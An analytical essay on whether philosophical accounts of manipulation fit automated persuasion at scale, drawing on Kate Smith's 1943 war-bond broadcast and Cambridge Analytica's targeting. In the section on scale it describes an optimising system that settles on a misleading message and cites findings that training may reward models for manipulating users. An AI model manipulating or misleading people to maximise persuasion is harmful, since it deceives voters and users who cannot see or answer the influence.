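# Automated Persuasion at Population Scale: Do Accounts of Manipulation Made for Human Speakers Still Apply?

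## What manipulation means between people, and what automation at scale changes

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and people usually consider it wrong. Everyday forms include flattery, guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). Most philosophical accounts of manipulation date from the late 1970s or after. Several grew out of debates about medical consent and advertising, and nearly all describe one person trying to influence another.

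Automated persuasion is influence on beliefs or behaviour through messages that a computer system writes, chooses or targets without a person approving each one. It works at population scale when it reaches so many people that a small average effect can change a collective outcome, such as an election. Targeted advertising, recommender systems and chatbots can all work this way. Whether accounts of manipulation made for human speakers still apply to these systems matters outside philosophy too, because European law now prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI and someone has to decide which uses the prohibition covers.

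### Persuasion, coercion, deception and what is left over

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two characters, Irving and Tonya. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his reasons have failed to persuade her. The entry doesn't specify the two options, so suppose their town is voting on a small property tax to pay for a new library. Tonya plans to vote no, and Irving, an old friend, wants her to vote yes.

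Irving first tried rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. He showed Tonya the council's figures. The tax would cost her 40 dollars a year, and the nearest library was half an hour away by car. She checked the figures, found them correct, and decided she would rather keep the 40 dollars.

Irving could coerce Tonya instead. If he were also her landlord, he could threaten to end her lease unless she voted yes and sent him a photograph of the ballot. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that an incentive becomes coercive when it is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Tonya's judgement still works under such a threat, and she can see that Irving has changed the consequences of her options.

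Or Irving could deceive Tonya by telling her that the tax will lapse after two years when he knows it is permanent. Many philosophers treat deception, which produces a false belief, as one kind of manipulation among several, because a person can also manipulate someone without lying. Irving might remind Tonya of the nights he sat with her in hospital, hint that their friends will think her mean, raise the subject every day until she is sick of it, or make her doubt her arithmetic so much that she relies on his.

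These last tactics are the ones people most readily call manipulative, but defining manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion would include too much. Irving might show Tonya a photograph of children reading on the floor of a school corridor. The picture tells her nothing new and works on her feelings, but few people would call it manipulative, just as few object to graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs. Few object to people dressing up for job interviews either, though one day's clothes hardly justify the impression they are meant to make. A definition has to distinguish the guilt and the nagging from the photograph and the suit.

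An account of manipulation also has to leave open whether a particular act of manipulation is wrong. In another version of the story, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her emotions to find it. Most philosophers would say that he manipulates her and is right to do so. Allen Wood gives another reason to keep the two questions separate, which is that if "manipulation" simply meant "wrongful influence", nobody could explain what is wrong with an influence by pointing out that it is manipulative.

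### Hidden influence

Suppose Irving says nothing more to Tonya about the tax. Over the next two weeks, he gets three of their friends to mention to her, each as if by chance, how much their children miss the old library. Tonya changes her mind and believes she did so on her own.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online technology in 2019, defined manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, reads them as also requiring the hiding to succeed. On that reading, if Tonya sees through the arrangement with the friends, Irving has only tried to manipulate her.

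The account fits many kinds of cases, from misdirection to exploiting biases that people do not notice in themselves. It also explains why Tonya's decision is less her own than she thinks, since she cannot weigh, discount or resist an influence she does not know about.

The best theoretical argument for the view that manipulation must be hidden comes from Klenk, who rejects it. Manipulated people still act, and others hold them at least partly responsible for what they do, whereas coerced people are usually excused. If Tonya fully sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what went wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Either way, "manipulation" no longer names anything distinct. If the influence is hidden, however, Tonya can act willingly and still have a complaint, because she did not know what was moving her.

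Irving could also work in the open. "After all those nights I sat with you in hospital," he says, "you would vote against the one thing I have asked for." Tonya recognizes the tactic and knows what he wants, but she votes yes anyway and feels wretched about it. We would ordinarily call Irving's behavior manipulative, even though he hid nothing. Nagging and peer pressure raise the same problem, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a target can hardly fail to notice them.

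Some defenders of the hidden-influence account deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. They argue that if Tonya could not resist, Irving coerced her, and if she could resist but gave in, she knowingly acted on a bad reason. But a few reproachful words are nothing like a threatened eviction, so it is wrong to call them coercion, and the alternative puts a guilt trip in the same class as a weak argument. Other writers say the manipulator hides the intention behind the influence rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires methods that let the manipulator deny what he was after. But Irving has no wish to hide or deny his intention, because he wants Tonya to know exactly which vote will restore his good opinion of her.

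Hiddenness, then, is not necessary for manipulation. Klenk adds that it is not sufficient either, since a patient may never notice the nurse who assists at an operation, yet the nurse is not manipulating anyone. Hiddenness is still one of the most common means of manipulation, and different things can be hidden. Tonya may know that somebody is trying to influence her but not who, know who but not why, or know both and still not notice the technique.

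### Trickery

Robert Noggle's 1996 account models manipulation on lying. A liar tries to give someone a belief that the liar takes to be false. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals", and pictures the manipulator moving psychological levers away from their proper settings. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account of manipulation but argues against it.

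The main strength of this account is that it covers many kinds of manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives his victim a false belief about Desdemona, a groundless suspicion and excessive jealousy, and the same description fits all three. The account also covers the open guilt trip, which the hidden-influence account struggles to explain. Irving's kindness in hospital gave Tonya a reason to be grateful but no reason to hand over her vote. He is trying to make her feel guilt that the facts do not support, which is manipulative even though she can see him doing it. The photograph of the children is not manipulative on this account, because sympathy is an apt response to their situation.

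Proponents disagree about whose ideals count. For Noggle, they are the influencer's own. If Irving sincerely believes that friends owe each other their votes, he is trying to give Tonya a feeling he considers correct, so on Noggle's version he does not manipulate her, even if he is wrong about friendship. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which Irving would still be manipulating Tonya if his belief is wrong. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The choice rarely matters much between friends, but it matters a good deal when the influencer is an automated system that may have no opinion about what people ought to feel.

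The standard counterexamples involve pressure. In one of Klenk's, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Her belief that he might do it may be accurate, and her alarm suits the situation. None of Noggle's levers is out of place, yet this is emotional blackmail, a clear case of manipulation. Klenk puts guilt trips in the same group, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as trickery. The difference probably depends on whether the guilt is excessive. If Tonya really had treated Irving badly, his reproach might involve no trickery and still pressure her for her vote.

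Klenk has a second kind of counterexample, in which a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she has noticed that they care, and wins office. The voters reason well from sound premises. Klenk thinks that she manipulates them all the same. This is less convincing than the blackmail. The voters received reasons that they could inspect and reject, which is what rational persuasion offers, and one can think the politician a hypocrite without thinking her voters manipulated. Intuitions about the case depend on how much weight one gives to the speaker's motives and how much to what reaches the listener. (Klenk's own proposal, the indifference account, locates the fault in choosing a means of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons; the 2025 ChatGPT update is the natural test for it.)

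### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 history of informed consent, described a patient whose doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. His argument has not convinced her and he has not forced her, but she takes the drug because refusing would be awkward and she wants to stay on good terms with him. Cases like hers suggest a scale of pressure, from rational persuasion, which exerts none, to coercion, which exerts the most, with manipulation in between. Irving would move along this scale by telling Tonya that he will not come to her birthday if the library loses by one vote.

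The idea accounts for exactly those tactics in which nobody hides anything or needs to believe anything false, such as sulking, nagging, peer pressure and the husband's threat over lunch. All of them penalize refusal. The idea also explains why manipulation seems to shade gradually into coercion.

Pressure fails as a general definition of manipulation because the three friends who dropped remarks about the library didn't pressure Tonya, and she never felt pushed. Iago doesn't threaten Othello either; he leaves a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion. Most writers on pressure can accept this, since they claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Klenk also objects that nobody has yet said precisely what pressure is. A student who hates drinking but drinks to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house is under pressure, but it is not obvious who is exerting it, or how.

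One solution is to join the accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Noggle has since looked for a common element, and in *Manipulation* (2025) he argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement, as Tonya does if the nagging wears her down and she votes yes while still thinking that no is the better vote. Shlomo Cohen, whose book appeared within months of Noggle's, thinks the search for a common element is misguided. He holds that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear examples, and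 that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will sort them.

Philosophers are still debating manipulation. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, describes plans for a debate between Noggle and Cohen in September 2026 and for comments on it by four other authors in March 2027.

### Five questions for any case

The lack of a settled definition is less of an obstacle than it looks. Barnhill has argued that, for practical purposes, it is often better to identify the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, and to ask whether influence of that sort is a problem, than to argue about the word. The three accounts rely on a few such features: what the influencer meant to do, whether the influence gave the target reasons, and what the target could see. Two more assumptions are missing from the definitions because stories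 about friends, spouses and doctors take for granted that there is one target, whom the influencer knows, and one influencer, whom the target can find afterwards. The three features and two assumptions give five questions.

1. Did anyone intend the influence? Irving did. He wanted Tonya's vote and picked a tactic to get it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, separate a general requirement, that the manipulator be capable of intentions at all, from a specific one, that the manipulator have an intention with a certain content, such as Noggle's intention to make someone fall short of an ideal. Whether manipulation needs either is in dispute.

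2. Did it work through reasons? The council's figures did and the hospital reproach did not. Many cases are harder than these. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, and not that 10 per cent die, states a fact that bears on the decision, yet some evidence suggests that the first wording makes patients likelier to agree to it.

3. Was it hidden? If so, the next thing to establish is what the target could not see: that anyone was trying to influence her at all, who it was, what they wanted, or how they went about it.

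4. Who was the audience? Irving's reproach was for Tonya alone, and it drew on a history that only the two of them share. Other influences go to everybody at once, or to a type of person, or to each of a million people in a different form.

5. Who answers for it? Tonya can confront Irving, demand an apology and warn their friends about him.

The makers of a persuasive system cannot excuse how it influences people by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. The surgeon has to put the odds in one form or the other, and even if she gives both, one must come first. Defenders of gentle steering sometimes conclude from this that choosing the form on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump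 a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a system that cannot avoid influencing people may still do so in better or worse ways.

### What changes at scale

Suppose the library tax goes to a statewide vote, and Irving's committee buys a system that writes and sends political messages. A volunteer gives it one instruction, to raise support for the tax. The system drafts several hundred messages, sends each to a random group of voters, and records how many in each group then say they will vote yes. It drops the messages that did badly and drafts new ones that resemble the best. Three of the messages go to 10,000 people each. The council's figures persuade 100 of them, and a reproach about selfish neighbours persuades 130. A message that makes the tax sound temporary persuades 160, so the system sends that one to everybody else.

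Nobody on the committee asked for a misleading message or weighed an honest message against a dishonest one. The system compared 160 with 130 and 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm of this general kind, which tries variations of content and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. According to the encyclopedia, such an algorithm could well end up with influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately. Such a system measures success, and both a good reason and a well-placed reproach can produce it.

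The same pressure toward manipulation can arise earlier, when a company trains the model that will write the messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that current methods of training on people's ratings may reward models for manipulating users. It also cites studies in which models became more persuasive when researchers trained them directly on whether a user had been convinced.

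One source can now also send different messages to different people. Broadcasting has long let one speaker reach millions, but everyone heard the same words, including the speaker's opponents, who could reply. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, compare online influence to billboards that follow people around and change according to who is looking. Tonya might read that the library will have a quiet room for adults while her neighbour reads that it will be built for noisy toddlers. They don't see each other's messages, so they don't notice the conflict.

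No human reads most of the messages in an automated campaign. At one minute per message, a million messages would take one person more than 16,000 hours to read, or about eight years of full-time work. Anyone who approves such a campaign approves an instruction, a budget and perhaps a sample, whereas Irving knew every word he said to Tonya.

A campaign can change the result of a vote even if it has little effect on each voter. If it reaches N voters and raises each one's probability of voting yes by d, the expected gain is about N × d yes votes. With two million voters and a rise of half a percentage point, that is 10,000 votes, and if all of them would otherwise have been no votes, the margin moves by 20,000. Tonya's chance of voting differently because of the campaign is one in 200. She and nearly everyone else who received it could truthfully say that it did almost nothing to them, yet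 the tax might still pass because of it. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar call this kind of influence stochastic manipulation.

Bengio and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people come across AI-generated content every day, and they tabulate experiments that measured how much such content changed people's agreement with a statement. In one, with 25,982 participants, short AI-written texts on policy issues shifted agreement by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written texts. In another, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI systems shifted it by 12 points. These shifts are far larger than the half point in the example, but they are changes in what people said in a study, which may not carry over to how they vote. Outside the laboratory, a campaign has to pay to get its messages seen, its opponents send messages of their own, and people have more to lose by changing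 their minds. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence so far that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human manipulation. The argument from scale needs only a very small effect, but that effect has to persist under these conditions.

Scale also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Othello eventually learns what Iago did because Iago's wife, Emilia, exposes him. Jongepier and Klenk remark that few people play Emilia's role in online manipulation. They add that people who discover a human manipulator usually know whom to be angry with, whereas someone steered by a personalised feed may feel only confusion or fatigue. In the library campaign, Tonya might have a complaint against the volunteer who typed the instruction, the committee as deployer (the party that uses an AI system for some purpose), the provider that developed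 the system and put it on the market, or the platform that delivered the message. Each could truthfully say that they never wrote or saw the sentence she objects to.

Experts may disagree about whether someone has been manipulated even when they know the facts of the case. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs as their own. This is a version of the hidden-influence account, so it would exclude Irving's open guilt trip. They concede that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. As an example of arguably beneficial persuasion, they list an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage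 points, an effect that lasted at least two months.

The disagreement matters in practice because a company that wants to monitor its model for manipulative output must first define what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the definition is too broad, the company will probably also restrict beneficial uses of AI in teaching, emotional support and commerce.

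## Kate Smith's 1943 radio appeal for war bonds

Broadcasters were persuading millions of strangers long before computers could write to them, so accounts of manipulation modelled on people like Irving and Tonya already have to be extended to cover radio. One day of American radio in 1943 is a good test of how far they can be extended, because sociologists began interviewing the listeners the next day.

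On 21 September 1943 the singer Kate Smith asked listeners to the CBS network to buy war bonds, loans to the United States government to help pay for the war. Smith was a star, and Malmberg (2018), in *Toisenlaista amerikkalaista valtavirran mediasosiologiaa*, puts the audience of her daily programmes at about 23 million. She had made two day-long appeals before. The first raised one million dollars and the second two million, according to Jeřábek (1996) in *Hadley Cantril a Robert K. Merton*. The September appeal, her third, raised 39 million.

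Smith came on the air at eight in the morning and told listeners that she would be in the studio all day to persuade them to buy bonds. By two the next morning she had spoken 62 times, usually every quarter of an hour, for a minute or two at a time. Listeners phoned in their orders to operators at CBS stations around the country.

Accounts of the broadcast differ slightly on its length. Jeřábek and Malmberg both give 18 hours, which matches the start and finish times, while TIME magazine reported 17 during the war. All three give a total of $39 million, which was the amount pledged. The Treasury may have received less, since people in radio knew, according to TIME, that too many bond pledges were going unfulfilled. The pledges averaged about $1.70 for each of Smith's 23 million regular listeners. Even so, this was a remarkable result for mass persuasion, since the measured effects of political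 advertising are usually small.

### The study

Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed Columbia University's radio research, telephoned CBS the morning after the broadcast and got money from the network's research budget to study it. His colleague Robert Merton led the study and published it with Marjorie Fiske and Alberta Curtis in 1946 as *Mass Persuasion*.

The team interviewed 100 people in and around New York. Of these, 75 came from the list of people who had phoned in orders, and 25 had listened without ordering. The interviews took place in people's homes and usually lasted three or four hours. Interviewers asked few prepared questions until people had described in their own words what had struck them. The team went back to 65 of the 100 to fill gaps or check conclusions, then tested their main hypotheses in a survey of 978 people from the same area. They could also compare what listeners remembered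 with a transcript of everything Smith had said.

These methods are better for studying how the appeal worked than for measuring how much it achieved. The team had picked most of the interviewees because they had ordered bonds, and 88 of the 100 were women. Nobody could observe how many bonds the same audience would have bought that week without Smith. Of the 74 people whom the team sorted by motive, 43 already intended to buy a bond when the broadcast began. Smith probably affected when many of them bought more than whether they bought. Merton wondered whether some celebrity bond drives did more for the celebrity's reputation as a patriot than for sales.

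According to the transcript, Smith never mentioned that bonds were a safe place for savings, or that the money might buy something nice after the war. More than half of her appeals concerned sacrifice: 26 per cent were about soldiers, 20 per cent about civilians and 5 per cent about her own long day at the microphone. Listeners most often recalled her story about a veteran who had lost both legs. He had saved for years to buy artificial ones, but spent the money on bonds instead. Smith asked listeners what sacrifice of theirs, or hers, could compare with his. She told the story twice, and telephone orders jumped each time.

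### Why listeners felt that she meant them

About 6 per cent of the appeals used phrases such as "you and I" or "you can help me". Listeners told interviewers they felt Smith was speaking to them directly, and some behaved as if they were keeping her company. "We never left her that day," one woman said. "We stood by her side." Psychologists later called this "parasocial interaction". The encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters* traces the term to a 1956 article by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, which described the "seeming face-to-face relationship" that viewers develop with television hosts.

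Listeners also thought Smith sincere, and much of that trust predated the broadcast. When asked, they said they saw her more as a patriot than as an entertainer. Merton discusses the reasons in a chapter that appeared in Catalan as *El context social i cultural de la persuasió de massa* (2013). More than half of the interviewees brought up her looks without prompting. They described a large, plain woman who made no effort to be glamorous, and they took this as a sign that she was not pretending to be anything else. Above all, she seemed to practise what she preached, because she was giving up her own day and half her night while telling listeners that the war demanded sacrifice. Merton calls this propaganda of the deed, as distinct from propaganda of words.

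Smith's effort was weaker evidence than listeners took it to be. Her 62 talks, at a minute or two each, added up to roughly one to two hours of speaking. More importantly, staying up until two in the morning showed that she was committed to selling bonds, but not that a listener ought to buy another one or that she cared about that listener in particular.

Merton thought that people craved sincerity because they rarely encountered it. The interviewees felt that advertisers, salesmen and politicians were trying to manipulate them all day long, and one complained that the friendliness of people at her work was basically false. Merton called this *pseudo-Gemeinschaft*, from the German word for a community held together by shared values. It means pretending to take a personal interest in someone to manipulate them better. Popular books of the time taught it as a skill. Merton argued that people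 who live among such pretences look anxiously for anyone who seems genuine. One of Smith's followers said that she would feel terrible if Smith turned out to be a fraud.

The idea bears on what is hidden in manipulation. A customer facing a salesman who pretends to like her knows who is trying to influence her and what he wants her to buy. Her only false belief is that he likes her, and on the trickery account that is enough to make his friendliness manipulative. Smith is a harder case because she may have been entirely sincere. "You can help me" was true of everyone who heard it, and she could care about her listeners in general. But a woman listening in her kitchen felt roughly as if Smith cared about her in particular, which Smith could not do because they had never met.

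It made little difference to bond sales whether Smith's feeling was real. Rough Type's *Social media as pseudo-community* describes a 1987 article by James Beniger, who studied the social effects of information systems. Beniger observed that the radio and television performers who seemed most sincere tended to do best, whether or not they were sincere.

### Guilt, fatigue and missing facts

Smith announced her purpose at eight in the morning, so the hidden-influence account gives little reason to object to her appeal, though the other accounts give more. The study identified 28 people who had not planned to buy a bond but became emotionally involved in the broadcast. Many had thought they had already done their share. The 28 heard an average of 16 talks before ordering, compared with 12 for emotionally involved listeners who had already planned to buy, and they mostly attributed their change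 of mind to renewed guilt. Most mentioned Smith's own sacrifice as a motive. One listener reasoned that if she did not buy a bond, Smith's effort would be in vain.

This closely resembles Irving's reproach about the nights in hospital. Smith had no private history with her listeners, so she used something they all had in common, the soldiers, and then made them feel obligated to her over the course of the day.

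Whether the appeal to guilt was trickery depends on whether the guilt was deserved, and that varied from one listener to the next. Someone with money to spare who had bought no bonds might have had good reason to feel guilty, but a family that had already bought every bond it could afford had none. A friend can find out which sort of person he is talking to, while a broadcaster knows only that both sorts are listening. Under the trickery account, the same words can therefore manipulate one listener and not another, a problem that rarely arises between friends.

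Some listeners also felt pressured and gave in out of exhaustion. TIME quotes one who "couldn't stand it no more" and wanted to go to bed, but her husband told her she couldn't until she had phoned in the order. Smith's appeal prompted his demand, which shows that part of a broadcast's pressure can come from other people in the room. The sociologist Eliot Freidson argued in the early 1950s that researchers were wrong to treat an audience as a mass of isolated individuals, since people mostly listened and watched in company and talked about the programs before and after.

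In the last chapter of *Mass Persuasion*, reprinted in Schramm's anthology *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Merton accepts that mass persuasion has to appeal to feeling. He objects to such an appeal as manipulative only when it takes the place of the relevant facts, not when people also have access to them. His example is the use of war bonds to limit inflation by taking money out of circulation, which people who designed bond campaigns could argue was too cold and difficult an idea to sell bonds. None of the six themes that Jeřábek lists from Smith's talks concerns inflation.

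By that test Smith's appeal looks manipulative, but the test leaves unclear whether a talk shuts out a fact by omitting it or only if listeners have no other way to learn it. Newspapers and magazines ran full-page advertisements for bonds, and other radio commentators mentioned the financial benefits. Hardly any one-minute talk would pass if it had to contain all the relevant facts, but if the facts only had to be available somewhere, almost any talk would pass in a country with a free press. The sensible reading lies somewhere in between and depends on what else a given listener is likely to hear.

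### The people who design the appeal

In the same chapter, Merton considers who is responsible for methods like these. He argues that propagandists must either give up some techniques that work or violate the moral standards of their society. If they measure success only by the number of people who act, that measure "inevitably pushes toward the use of whatsoever techniques 'work.'" The system in the library campaign also selects techniques by how many people act, but in 1943 people made the selection.

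Feelings do move people, but it doesn't follow that a campaign must keep the facts from them. Merton had heard the usual excuse that people are simply moved by emotion and not by information, which is a half-truth.

Merton was just as critical of researchers. He thought social scientists made a moral choice in deciding what to ask, even if they only reported that a technique would persuade a certain proportion of people and left others to decide how to use the finding. A researcher who cared about listeners' dignity would also ask whether constant emotional appeals dull their judgement, or how it affects soldiers' parents to hear that only their bonds will bring their sons home. (One of Smith's slogans was "Buy a bond and bring the boys back".) The warning applied to Merton's own team, since a broadcaster was paying them to find out why a broadcast had worked.

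Merton suspected that the worst harm was cumulative. One campaign might do little to anyone, but a society that hears effective half-truths all day may lose the trust that holds it together. The interviews offer only limited support for this, because they show that 100 New Yorkers felt surrounded by insincerity but not that propaganda had made them feel that way. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. It applies to anyone who devises or refines a technique of persuasion, including people who never address the public themselves.

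### Intending to influence whoever is listening

Smith did not know who was listening, but a speaker can intend to manipulate people without having a particular person in mind. Similarly, someone who leaves a poisoned bottle in a park means to harm whoever drinks from it. If the intent condition required a particular target, no broadcast could ever manipulate anyone, and a liar could escape blame by broadcasting the lie.

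The puzzle goes away once two kinds of intention are separated:

- Particular intention: there is some person, such as Tonya, and the speaker intends that she feel guilty and act on it.
- General intention: the speaker intends that whoever is listening feel guilty and act on it.

Irving intended to influence a particular person, whereas Smith intended to influence whoever was listening. Her intention applied to a woman in Queens as soon as that woman turned on her radio. If the woman later said, "Smith meant to make me feel that I hadn't done enough," she would be right, although Smith never thought about her. Noggle's definition of manipulation needs only a small change to cover this case, from intending to make someone fall short of an ideal to intending to make whoever hears the message fall short of it.

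Smith could intend each listener to order a bond even though she knew most would not. People often try to do things that they expect to fail at. Irving may have thought he had little chance of getting Tonya's vote, but he still meant to get it. It is enough that Smith addressed every listener in the hope that some would respond.

Intent towards a class of people is therefore sufficient, so a speaker can meet the intent condition when addressing millions of listeners instead of one, because only the audience has become vague. Whoever put the legless veteran into the script knew the story and could foresee how listeners would feel on hearing it. The volunteer in the library campaign also intended to win over whichever voters the system reached, but had no intention about how to do it. Smith's case does not settle whether the volunteer's general intention is enough to meet the condition.

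### What the comparison with broadcasting assumes

Automated persuasion could be defended as only broadcasting with better equipment, on the grounds that societies have long known how to manage broadcasting. The comparison depends on three assumptions, all of which held in 1943.

1. There is an identifiable speaker. Listeners knew Smith's voice and her record, which gave them some basis for trusting her and someone to blame if they regretted it.

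2. There is one message that everybody can hear. The husband and wife arguing at bedtime had heard the same programme, and so could their neighbours. Merton's team could count the appeals to sacrifice because there was a single transcript to count them in.

3. Critics can answer the message. Some listeners, usually the better educated, resented the emotional approach, and one called it "a sad commentary" that Americans needed entertainment before they would buy war bonds. TIME reported that for the Fifth War Bond Drive the organisers were determined to make radio appeals more impersonal and conservative.

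The third protection was the weakest. The criticism came after people had placed their orders, and few public figures would have wanted to argue against buying bonds during a war. But the critics at least knew what Smith had said and that she had said it.

Newer forms of persuasion remove these assumptions one at a time. Targeted advertisements and AI-written text messages can give people different messages, covert accounts can hide who is speaking, and a private conversation with a chatbot can exclude critics who might have answered. Beniger partly predicted this in 1987, when he wrote that computers would let mass media imitate personal conversation, limited only by their output technology, computing power and artificial intelligence.

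## Cambridge Analytica and targeted political advertising

Kate Smith's listeners all heard the same appeal, but targeted advertising lets a campaign choose who sees a message and adapt the wording to different kinds of people. The best-known attempt to do this with psychology came from Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm plainly intended to influence voters and boasted of its methods to clients, but it is much less clear whether it changed many votes, or any.

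### What the firm did and claimed

The ICO (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, described the firm's methods in a letter to Parliament. Its investigators had gone through 31 servers, 42 laptops and other computers, and 700 terabytes of data. The process they pieced together went roughly like this:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected data about their Facebook friends. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people.
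2. Kogan compared the quiz answers with the pages that people had "liked", then used the pattern to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the quiz.
3. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell data to SCL, the group behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. The data eventually covered about 30 million American voters.
4. SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location with the voter files and consumer data it already held. It gave them scores for party leaning, voting frequency and personality.
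5. It grouped voters with similar scores, so that a client could aim advertisements at each group.

In its marketing material, SCL claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. The ICO thought this was probably exaggerated, since the most detailed file it listed had about 3,000 data points on 100 million people. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About* reported that Alexander Nix, who ran the firm, claimed it had tested more than 175,000 variations of Facebook advertisements in a single day, based on personality types. The firm's chief data officer told an undercover reporter that Trump had won because of its data and research. In reply, Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, called such talk "an overblown sales pitch" (CNN, 2018).

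The ICO found little new in the firm's technology. Most of it was free software that data scientists commonly use, and some of the firm's own staff doubted that the predictions were reliable. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The ICO suspected that Kogan's data had informed advertising in the 2016 election, but it could not establish which of the data, if any, was used in a particular campaign.

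Fortune (2018) noted that the firm's executives had already admitted that the Trump campaign did not use their psychological profiles. This admission does not show what the firm did for its other clients. According to emptywheel's *Trump’s Campaign Didn’t Use Cambridge Analytica’s Pyschographics; Did His SuperPAC?* (2017), the firm had a team of 13 at the campaign's offices in San Antonio but also worked for a separate group raising money to support Trump.

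Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain, SCL Elections received an £18,000 fine for failing to comply with an ICO order, and Nix was disqualified from acting as a company director for seven years. Briant (2026) argues in *Meta’s $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm* that Facebook's owner has largely escaped accountability for the political use of the data.

### The missing comparison

Testing whether psychological targeting changed votes would have required an experiment that randomly assigned voters to see either tailored or ordinary advertisements, then compared how the two groups voted. Cambridge Analytica never published such an experiment. Trump's victory doesn't show that the targeting worked, because his campaign did many other things that could have won votes.

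There were also good reasons to doubt that the targeting worked. Someone's "likes" are an imperfect guide to their personality, as is personality to which advertisements will appeal to them, and people can like an advertisement without changing their vote. Political professionals in both parties told Euronews (2018) that there was little evidence that the firm had been effective, or that its information was worth more than the basic voter files any campaign could get.

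None of this proves that the targeting failed. The best guide to what it could have achieved is the evidence on other political advertising.

### How much political advertising changes

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, repeated one experiment 59 times over 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign. They showed 34,000 people either real presidential advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked them about the candidates. On average, a political advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even across all 59 experiments. A later *Errata* corrects eight numbers in the paper without changing its conclusions.

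A small average effect could hide strong responses from some people and backlash from others. Targeting is useful only if voters respond differently, and Coppock and colleagues found little sign that they do. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. But they did not sort people by personality, so they didn't test Cambridge Analytica's idea.

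They also measured only the effect of one more advertisement on people who had already seen many. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, published in March 2026, tested the effect of the advertising as a whole. Their study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the election, Meta removed every political advertisement from the feeds of some of them, chosen at random. The Facebook users who still received political advertisements saw about 23 a week.

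Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Trump, the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations. One reason may be that the campaigns were mostly not trying to change minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users in the study saw, 46 per cent asked for donations and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. Most went to people who already supported the candidate's party, and independents saw the fewest.

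Advertising can be worth paying for even when its effect is too small to detect. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the advertisements' effect on the party behind them was between a loss of 2 votes and a gain of 42 for every 1,000 of its supporters on Facebook. At the favourable end of their estimates, the extra donations alone would have more than covered the cost.

### Whether tailoring helps

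MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a direct test of targeting that Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023. The team first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, to learn which videos worked on whom. They then showed 5,000 others the best video overall, a random one, or one that a model had picked for people like them. Targeting by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best video, although the advantage was much smaller for some campaigns. Adding traits such as age and moral values brought no further benefit.

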